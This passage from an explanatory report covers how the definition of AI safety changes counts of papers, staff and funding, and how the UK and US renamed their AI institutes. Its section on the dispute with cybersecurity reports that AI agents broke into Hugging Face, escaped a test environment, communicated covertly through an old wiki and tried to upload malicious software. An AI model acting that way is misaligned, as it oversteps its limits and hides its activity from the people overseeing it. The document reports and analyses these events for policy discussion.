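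Nobody seems to have shown that either camp took money from the other. They relied on largely different sponsors. The research institute Gebru founded in 2021, for example, started with $3.7 million from donors such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, while money for AI safety came mainly from funders concerned with global catastrophes. The two camps more plausibly competed for the attention of journalists and legislators, but they are no longer the only groups in the dispute. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR listeners, describes a range of competing voices and pictures figures as different as Gebru, Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

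### The dispute with cybersecurity

Booth (2026, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*) reported in TIME that by October 2026 people who worked on AI safety were also clashing with cybersecurity specialists over how to keep AI under control and who should decide whether it is safe.

That summer's incidents had intensified the disagreement. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate with each other and tried to upload malicious software to a public code repository. Kapoor and Narayanan, who seek a middle ground between the two communities, report that AI safety researchers largely saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment and expected the problem to grow as agents learned to reason covertly.

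In September, Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra briefed US senators on the dangers of AI. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Rob T. Lee (2026), a specialist in digital forensics, complained that his profession had no part in the political response, pointing out that nobody in the room came from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. He wanted the conversation to focus on the systems already in use instead of doomsday and miracle cures.

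Lee was arguing for his own profession's place in the field, like the biosafety officers who want their work to count as a science. He may still be right about the meeting. The choice of experts also affects which solutions officials hear about. An alignment researcher tends to propose changing how companies train their models, while a security specialist tends to propose stricter isolation, fewer permissions and better logs. The Hugging Face break-in supports both approaches, since the agents pursued a goal they should not have had and also found a way out of the test environment.

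### Counting papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project that tracks research. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2 percent of all AI research. According to *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO counts an article if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions.

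That rule covers bias, explainability, resistance to corrupted data and training for the people who use AI systems. It normally leaves out philosophical arguments about fairness, most research on privacy, and work on public policy. It also leaves out research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not qualify. The Observatory had staff label a sample of articles by hand, then built software to imitate their judgements. It warns that the results are estimates.

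Newer data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether. In the previous edition the American share was 30 percent. The drop probably comes from changes in the underlying data, since moving the window by one year could hardly cause it, especially as China's share stayed at 12 percent. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work and a revised classification of research fields.

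Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh applied a much stricter rule in 2023. They searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers. They kept 383 after removing those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one use, such as electricity grids.

The largest group among the 383 papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause model errors. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI system that resists correction or changes its own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this as evidence that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering. But the result comes partly from their search, which included the term "robust", a standard statistical word for methods that cope with bad data. They also left out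 most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, a limitation they acknowledge.

When the same two researchers later added papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations, along with some individual authors, their collection grew from 383 to 1,780 papers. Only part of the increase came from the wider rule, because they also extended the search from November 2023 to July 2025, while the field was growing fast.

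A third approach is to count papers at leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that three major machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model sorted them into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers misalignment and risks from advanced AI, while papers on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability go into the other classes. The safety class contains 2,328 papers (4.2 percent of the total), and its share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

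The conference count includes only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. Comparing this with the Observatory's 45,000 exaggerates the effect of the definition, because the Observatory searched a far larger collection. Comparing shares is fairer. The 215 papers were about 1 percent of those the conferences accepted in these years, while the Observatory's 45,000 were 2 percent of AI research.

Safety's share of AI research also depends on which papers are included in the total. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. That is 12 percent, but the total excludes the many AI papers that have nothing to do with generative AI.

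### The same papers under four rules

Measuring the effect of a definition alone requires applying different definitions to the same papers. The conference count makes this possible because it divides its 2,328 papers into 17 topics. Two of them, adversarial robustness (298 papers) and red-teaming (286), deal largely with deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, so anyone who follows Lin and colleagues could classify both as security rather than safety. A third topic, safeguards (199), also deals largely with misuse.

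| What counts as AI safety | Papers | Share of all 55,794 |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without adversarial robustness and red-teaming | 1,744 | 3.1% |
| Also without safeguards | 1,545 | 2.8% |
| Only scalable oversight, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control and model organisms | 239 | 0.4% |

The last row is close to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. Scalable oversight means supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided, and model organisms are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. This row's figure is about a tenth of the first row's, although the papers and conferences are the same.

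This count leaves out the two largest topics, interpretability (657 papers) and alignment training (457 papers). Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may help detect a scheming machine but is also useful for fixing an ordinary product. Alignment training may include methods for making chat models more helpful as well as attempts to control far more powerful systems. Someone who believed that all of this work would help prevent a catastrophe could add both topics and get 1,353 papers, so even people who agree that extinction is the main problem could arrive at very different totals.

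The definition of AI safety also affects how fast the field appears to have grown. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. Counting adversarial robustness as security research instead would remove a large part of the early field and probably make the later growth look steeper.

Some of the growth may be relabelling, as it was in nanotechnology. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, so most of the new papers came from people outside the established groups. They may have started new research, or they may have called their existing work on language models safety research once the subject became popular. The classification used only titles and abstracts, which aren't enough to distinguish the two.

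### Counting people

Counts of people usually begin with a list of organisations. In September 2025, groups focused on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

These figures leave out researchers who work on safety in ordinary university departments or at companies that don't use the label, and there are probably many of them. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 conference papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, so a list of such organisations would miss many of the people who wrote the rest. The conference count also misses some links, around 10 percent by its own estimate.

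Counting everyone at each listed organisation can also make the total too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge might add 25 people, but its research is broad, and perhaps only a quarter of it concerns the most advanced AI. Including trainees would change the total much more, since 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time staff a year earlier.

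Company staff are especially hard to count from outside. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese guessed that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, had between 25 and 95 safety researchers in total, out of more than 3,000 employees. A company could have given a higher figure by counting everyone who trained its chat models to be harmless.

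### Counting money

McAleese counted only research on risks from advanced AI, such as extinction, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Under this definition, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022. He estimated that the four companies contributed $32 million a year, by multiplying a guessed number of researchers by twice a typical salary.

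McAleese's estimate for universities ranges from $220,000 a year to $64 million, nearly 300 times as much, depending on which academics are counted. The low figure includes only those connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that funded much of the early work on AI risk, while the high figure adds others. He settled on about $1 million, plus $10 million for a programme that the US National Science Foundation had announced for 2023. A slightly different idea of which university research is relevant would have justified $500,000 or $50 million.

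Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and even its spending for a single year has no single total. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives the figures for 2025:

| What counts | Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Published grants from its fund for advanced AI | $324 million |
| Its own figure for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field | $351 million |
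| Published grants from the AI fund and a second fund for global catastrophic risks | $409 million |

The highest total is 26 percent above the lowest. Part of the difference comes from grants that the public database doesn't list, so differing definitions of "AI safety" don't account for all of it.

The growth since 2024 is much larger than these differences. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. All three figures cover the same portfolio. The funder attributes the increase to its belief that AI could transform the world within a few years and its wish to prepare organisations for new donors. It mentions no change in what "AI safety" means, so this looks like another case in which the decision to spend came first.

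However, the portfolio combines safety with security, so someone who separates the two by intent can't tell from the total how much went to each, or whether security specialists gained from the incidents of 2026.

Manifund also lists what 13 funders expect to give in 2026, totalling about $1.85 billion. Some money is counted twice because a few of the funders give to one another. The total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose "AI resilience" programme covers defence against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Without the Foundation, the total falls to $1.6 billion. By 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of its grants for model safety, which an analyst might prefer to count alone. The total also includes $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, which is the most it plans to give across all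 its interests, including animal welfare.

The list also leaves out government budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety research. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which would come to $50 million a year if spread evenly. Manifund mentions the promise separately but doesn't add it to the main table.

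A programme can change its name and keep its funding. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, now runs its AI safety grants under the name "Science of Trustworthy AI". Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $20 million to AI safety in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. Anyone who counted only programmes with "safety" in the title would miss this one and record a fall in funding.

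Definitions affect grants more directly when a funder uses them to screen applications. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, the project automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A group that wanted to remove racial bias from hiring software would be screened out, although the Observatory would count its papers as AI safety research.

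## What changed when governments renamed AI safety institutes and AI itself?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, and in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The new names had little visible effect on funding. Britain's institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research five months after it was renamed, and the American institute receives $10 million a year, the same sum Congress allowed it in 2024. Both governments changed what they asked their institutes to study, but the American policy clearly changed before the name did.

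### From safety to security in Britain

The British body has had four names. The government set it up in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Ministers had committed the £100 million before the name included "safety".

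When the government announced the institute in 2023, it promised that the institute would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. The founding policy paper listed four subjects for testing: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the systems' own safety and security, and loss of control.

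Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and explained it to Parliament ten days later. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said the institute's work concerned serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that it did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

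"Always" does not fit the 2023 documents, which put bias and misinformation in the institute's remit, but it fits the institute's testing better. In May 2024 the institute published results for five language models. The results covered the models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act alone and how easily users could get round their safeguards, but not bias. A progress report three months earlier had mentioned racially biased pictures from image generators, so the institute had paid bias a little attention.

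Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, and gave the Fairness Innovation Challenge as an example. The government had launched that £400,000 competition in October 2023, a month before the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, so its funding was not moved out of the institute in 2025.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle also promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. But he kept loss of control in the remit, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

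Some work on misinformation also continued under other headings. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities reported in *Science* on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| | 2023–2024 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated remit | From bias and misinformation to loss of control | Weapons, cyber-attacks, crime and loss of control, but not bias or free speech |
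| Teams | Misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, safeguards | Much the same, plus criminal misuse and alignment |
| Grants | £8.5 million for "systemic AI safety" | £5 million Challenge Fund, and an Alignment Project of £15 million, later £27 million |
| Publications | Tests of hacking, biology and autonomy | Similar tests, plus political persuasion |

The Alignment Project is the strongest evidence that the institute continued safety research after dropping "safety" from its name. The project opened in July 2025 and offered researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing time. The partners included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the fund to £27 million, and the institute announced the project's first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries.

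Safety research usually concerns accidents and security research concerns attacks, so most alignment research belongs to safety. A body named for security was therefore funding research that its name appears to exclude. The fund's growth does not prove that the new name helped, because outside partners supplied part of the money and interest in alignment was rising everywhere.

The name may still have discouraged some applicants. A researcher studying biased hiring software who read Kyle's statement would probably have looked for money elsewhere. Only the institute's lists of applications from before and after February 2025 could show how many people did so.

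It is harder to tell whether a political decision came first. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and in his statement he praised American companies for leading on security risks. The government may have wanted a name that the new administration in Washington would like, but it did not give that reason. It announced the name, the narrower remit and the criminal misuse team together, so it is not possible to tell from the dates which prompted the others.

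### The American institute's three names

The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The "A" now stands for "Advancing" instead of "AI". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, also uses the new abbreviation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also calls itself CAISI.

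The policy changed several months before the first renaming. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order on AI that had given the institute much of its work. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In March *WIRED* reported that NIST had sent a new agreement to the companies and researchers who worked with the institute. The agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and it omitted earlier tasks on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. Partners were now expected to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Britain's minister had removed the study of bias from his institute's work, whereas American officials kept the word but changed which kind of bias they wanted people to study.

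Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre was to test AI systems for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

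The centre continued some of the institute's work, including its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024. Its publications changed more. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart had published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre's best-known report, published in September 2025, examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable than American ones, easier to hijack and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's views.

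Neither new name came with a lasting rise or cut in the institute's budget. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, and ABC News puts its 2026 allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart has. The budget may have changed in between, and inflation will have reduced what the money buys regardless of the name.

The centre did lose people and stability. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to a July report, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other staff had also left, and in November the centre still had no permanent director, though the head of NIST was filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

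These troubles are poor evidence against the name "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", which was ten months old when the first director arrived and left. Publication had not stopped entirely, either. In a document of 24 November, NIST asked the public to comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. But the draft was guidance on how to run a test, and the members of Congress were missing the results of tests on named companies' models.

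Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political appointees would soften findings to please the technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. If the budget rises, the new reporting line and the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents would explain it at least as well as the use of the words "Super Intelligence".

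### Summits and the network of institutes

Governments also stopped putting "safety" in the titles of their international meetings on AI.

| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |

The change began before Trump's return to office. The hosts in Seoul had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and France had settled on "Action" before the American election of November 2024. Host countries had their own reasons for wanting a wider subject, since most hoped to attract AI companies. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

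The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley had commissioned, kept its title in the editions published before the Paris and New Delhi summits. Scientists could therefore keep preparing a safety report for summits about something else, although the delegates had to divide their attention among many more subjects.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. Governments and a foundation promised more than $11 million there for research on the risks of AI-generated content. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes their joint work fairly well, since they had been comparing methods of testing AI models from the beginning. It also suited members such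 as Britain and the United States, which no longer called their own bodies "safety institutes".

Canada's institute kept "safety" in its name, and the government gave it C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than the American centre's US$10 million. A proper test of whether a name affects funding would track the budgets of all the members from 2024 and compare those that changed their names with those that did not, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea.

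### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

According to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026), Trump first complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025, at the launch of his AI Action Plan. In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would switch to "Super Intelligence", or SI. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

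The order requires the executive branch to use the new terms as far as the law permits, and adds that it "will not acknowledge" the old ones "in any applicable setting". The rule covers letters, websites, reports, press statements and policy documents. It does not cover statutes or change existing regulations, contracts or grants. In *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for privacy professionals, Dickey describes the immediate change as linguistic and warns that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems.

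For now, the two terms have the same legal meaning, because the order defines Super Intelligence as what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to achieve goals set by people. This definition includes spam filters. Until September 2026, most people used "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human, as Bostrom did in his book of that name. The meaning of "nanotechnology" had widened in a similar way, but that took about fifteen years and many people, whereas a single signed order changed the meaning of "superintelligence", at least in federal documents.

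Others have given SI a narrower meaning. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" in November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond explains that AI is an umbrella term that includes chess engines and spam filters, while SI means persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several respects. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that Congress would reserve SI for language models at or near that level. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. He clearly meant the older sense of the word, since a ban using the order's definition would also cover spam filters.

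The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition to put before Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he must also consider whether this definition should replace the statutory definition of AI. No proposed definition seems to have been public by 6 December, when Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the borrowed one. Kratsios may have met the deadline privately, since he has to submit the proposal but not publish it.

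Trump justified the new name as more accurate, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House objected that the old name implied mere imitation of human thought. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, writes that political and business leaders were also worried that public anger about AI and its data centres would slow the industry, and hoped a new label would change the public mood. The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves research priorities. McCarthy had picked "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to separate his research from someone else's, whereas Trump was renaming a technology that already had the government's full support.

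In a poll of Trump's followers on his social network, "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, but the only other option was "superior intelligence". When the polling company YouGov also offered "artificial intelligence", 53 percent of people thought it was the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence".

### How agencies complied

Federal officials mostly obeyed, according to Giella, but they left many pages with a mix of old and new terms. After the UN speech but before the order, a State Department official had already told American diplomats to change every reference to artificial intelligence in their documents and positions. In early December, the department's web page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, first called the project its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down.

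NASA's leaders pressed staff to carry out the order quickly. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal documents and recordings of meetings to describe how the order was changing the agency's communications and digital systems, and how the push for speed worried employees. Because of the order, a NASA explainer on AI that went online more than two years earlier is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). In a note on the page, NASA cites the order and says it is still updating its communications.

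NIST has a similar page, *Super intelligence* (2017). NIST staff edited it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order, and links under the new title still lead to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Anyone who searched federal websites by date could conclude that NIST was working on superintelligence in 2017. People who count grants could be misled in the same way. Searches of federal documents will probably find far fewer uses of "artificial intelligence" after September 2026 and far more of "super intelligence", even if every laboratory continues the same work.

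Outside the executive branch the order has no force. The day after Trump signed it, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Companies had more reason to be tactful. Elon Musk said he would rename his AI business SpaceXSI, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, corrected himself after saying "AI" at the White House. Representatives of other companies told Lawler that they would say "SI" to the president and federal agencies but did not expect the term to spread further. The nanotechnology executives whom Granqvist and her colleagues interviewed twenty years earlier had hedged similarly.

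### Did money or policy follow the new name?

The order itself does not shift any funding, because it exempts existing grants and covers the same technologies as before. The only resource it is certain to use is the time staff spend rewriting.

The closest thing to a grant programme under the new name is the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research at the Department of Energy's laboratories and elsewhere. So far, only its label has changed. The department has announced new awards from it to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now calls it an "SI-for-Science" project. But the same website dates the programme to November 2025, ten months before the order. Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed from the department's Office of Science had "AI" in their names, including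 MAESTRO, short for "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization". The scientists had presumably named their projects before they heard of the new term, and they still won awards.

In *Super Intelligence*, the National Science Foundation also gives one of its research areas a new name and describes itself as a major federal funder of "SI research". Applicants can learn from the new heading which word to use, but not whether more money is available. The first full test of whether the name affects funding will be the president's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027, which officials will write using the new terms. To show that the name had an effect, an analyst would have to compare each SI budget line with its AI predecessor and find a difference that the administration's existing enthusiasm for the technology did not explain.

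Safety policy became stricter even as the official language moved away from safety. Trump's officials spent 2025 removing the word "safety", and the name "Super Intelligence" was meant to sound promising. Yet on the day Trump signed the order, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that the Associated Press describes as a safety pact. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the Force had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It adds that a Senate bill requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

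Events in the summer of 2026 most likely caused this turn. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reports of systems escaping their makers' control alarmed the public. The government responded to these events and described its measures in its current vocabulary, but in 2024 officials would have called the same measures AI safety.

The name could have a larger effect if Congress adopts a new legal definition. In its client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects agencies to start using the term in their calls for proposals. It also lists laws that a new definition might affect, including those that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, and AI standards work at NIST. No researcher would lose eligibility if legislators changed the term but kept its present meaning. Under something like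 Hammond's definition, however, a team that trains software to find tumours in X-rays could fall outside a programme that had funded it for years, unless it could show that its software was a goal-directed agent.

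## Should AI safety be defined broadly or narrowly?

A broad definition of AI safety is probably better for deciding who can take part in the field, but it does nothing to protect a neglected problem, such as how to stop AI systems from deceiving their supervisors. Funders can protect such a problem by reserving money for it or inviting proposals on it, whatever they call the field. One of the strongest arguments for a narrow definition is that a vague one lets companies and researchers present ordinary improvements in AI as safety work. Many popular safety tests would allow this, though nobody has established how much funding has shifted as a result.

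### The case for including every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. Research on biased hiring software and research on machines that might seize power would both count. The definition excludes work with other aims, such as winning justice for people an AI system has already harmed, or using AI to give voters better representation.

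Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but use a narrower one in practice. Some restrict the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in a system, estimating how likely they are and reducing them. The two philosophers judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's main projects have in common and whether it would help reduce harm.

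Supporters of a broad definition object that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods have no special connection to catastrophe. A chatbot can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. If safety covered only future catastrophes, a team studying today's models would also have to argue that its results will apply to much more capable ones. Two teams could run similar experiments, but only the team that already worried about catastrophe would be likely to add that argument and so qualify as safety researchers.

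The engineering definition has a different flaw. It leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition therefore also keeps some of the most speculative research on catastrophe within the field.

Critics might fear that research on catastrophe would lose priority if AI safety were defined broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. Its ranking would then depend on how much harm it was likely to prevent compared with other research, and they suspect it would not rank first.

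The reply works only if funders are good at judging how much harm a project will prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that already chooses projects on this basis, and compare it with communities that do the same from a restricted set of projects. If a community judges perfectly, restricting its options can never improve its choices. But real funders can't measure the harm a project will prevent, so they rely on signs such as past publications and reviewers' enthusiasm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A real panel might therefore prefer that work even when research on future systems would prevent more harm.

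### Would a broad name win more allies?

The coalition argument for a broad definition is that more people will support a field that includes the harms they care about, and that their support will bring in money. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, for example, want AI safety to draw on the long experience of making aircraft and medicines safe.

AI safety does seem to have support to win among AI experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Many experts evidently share the concern without knowing the specialists' vocabulary.

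Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction is a distraction, while engineers complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model.

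A shared name might encourage the two camps to collaborate, but it would not remove the differences in their training and methods. Neither study shows that a broader field would receive more money.

### The case for concentrating on neglected problems

The main financial argument for a narrow definition is that a neglected problem loses funding when its field expands to include popular ones, unless the field's budget grows faster than the problem's share shrinks. Research that also improves a commercial product is especially likely to take a large share, because companies want it and many people already know how to do it.

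The original problems of AI safety can make up a small share of the field's papers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Under a definition centred on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, safety grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. But 72 percent of the 2,182 safety papers were on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, all of which are also useful for ordinary products. Only 28 dealt mainly with scheming, controlling untrusted models, testing for dangerous abilities or biological risks. Adding scalable oversight, agent foundations and model organisms raises the total to 181, or about 8 percent.

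These figures show that a definition written around catastrophe can still include mostly work on other problems. They don't establish that the neglected topics lost anything, because researchers published 38 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020, and even a small share of that total could mean many more papers than before.

Silva draws the opposite conclusion and wants safety research to include racial harm. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. Some studies had found that safety measures such as filters for toxic language harmed speakers of African American English, but the researchers presented this as an ethics problem. Because the classification was designed to put most papers on bias under ethics, Silva also checked the wording of the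 abstracts and found the same result. Ethics stayed at 5 to 7 percent of all papers while safety grew, so the publication record gives little support to the complaint about distraction, though funding may have followed a different pattern.

A narrow definition also lets researchers examine a few dangers more thoroughly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Some definitions leave out lesser harms to keep the analysis focused, and one sets the threshold at "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The paper warns that a misaligned model could also do harm well below that threshold, for example by flattering users in ways that reinforce their prejudices.

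A broad definition makes it harder to say when a system is safe enough. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University and others, defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment. It adds that nobody can assure safety without knowing what a system is for, because schools and hospitals accept different risks. Researchers using this definition would therefore have to set a new standard for each use.

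### When better AI passes for safer AI

If "safety" is vague enough, a developer can train a more capable model and announce the improvement as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks researchers use to compare models.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across models. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of scores and PC₁ is the weights. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the original scores.

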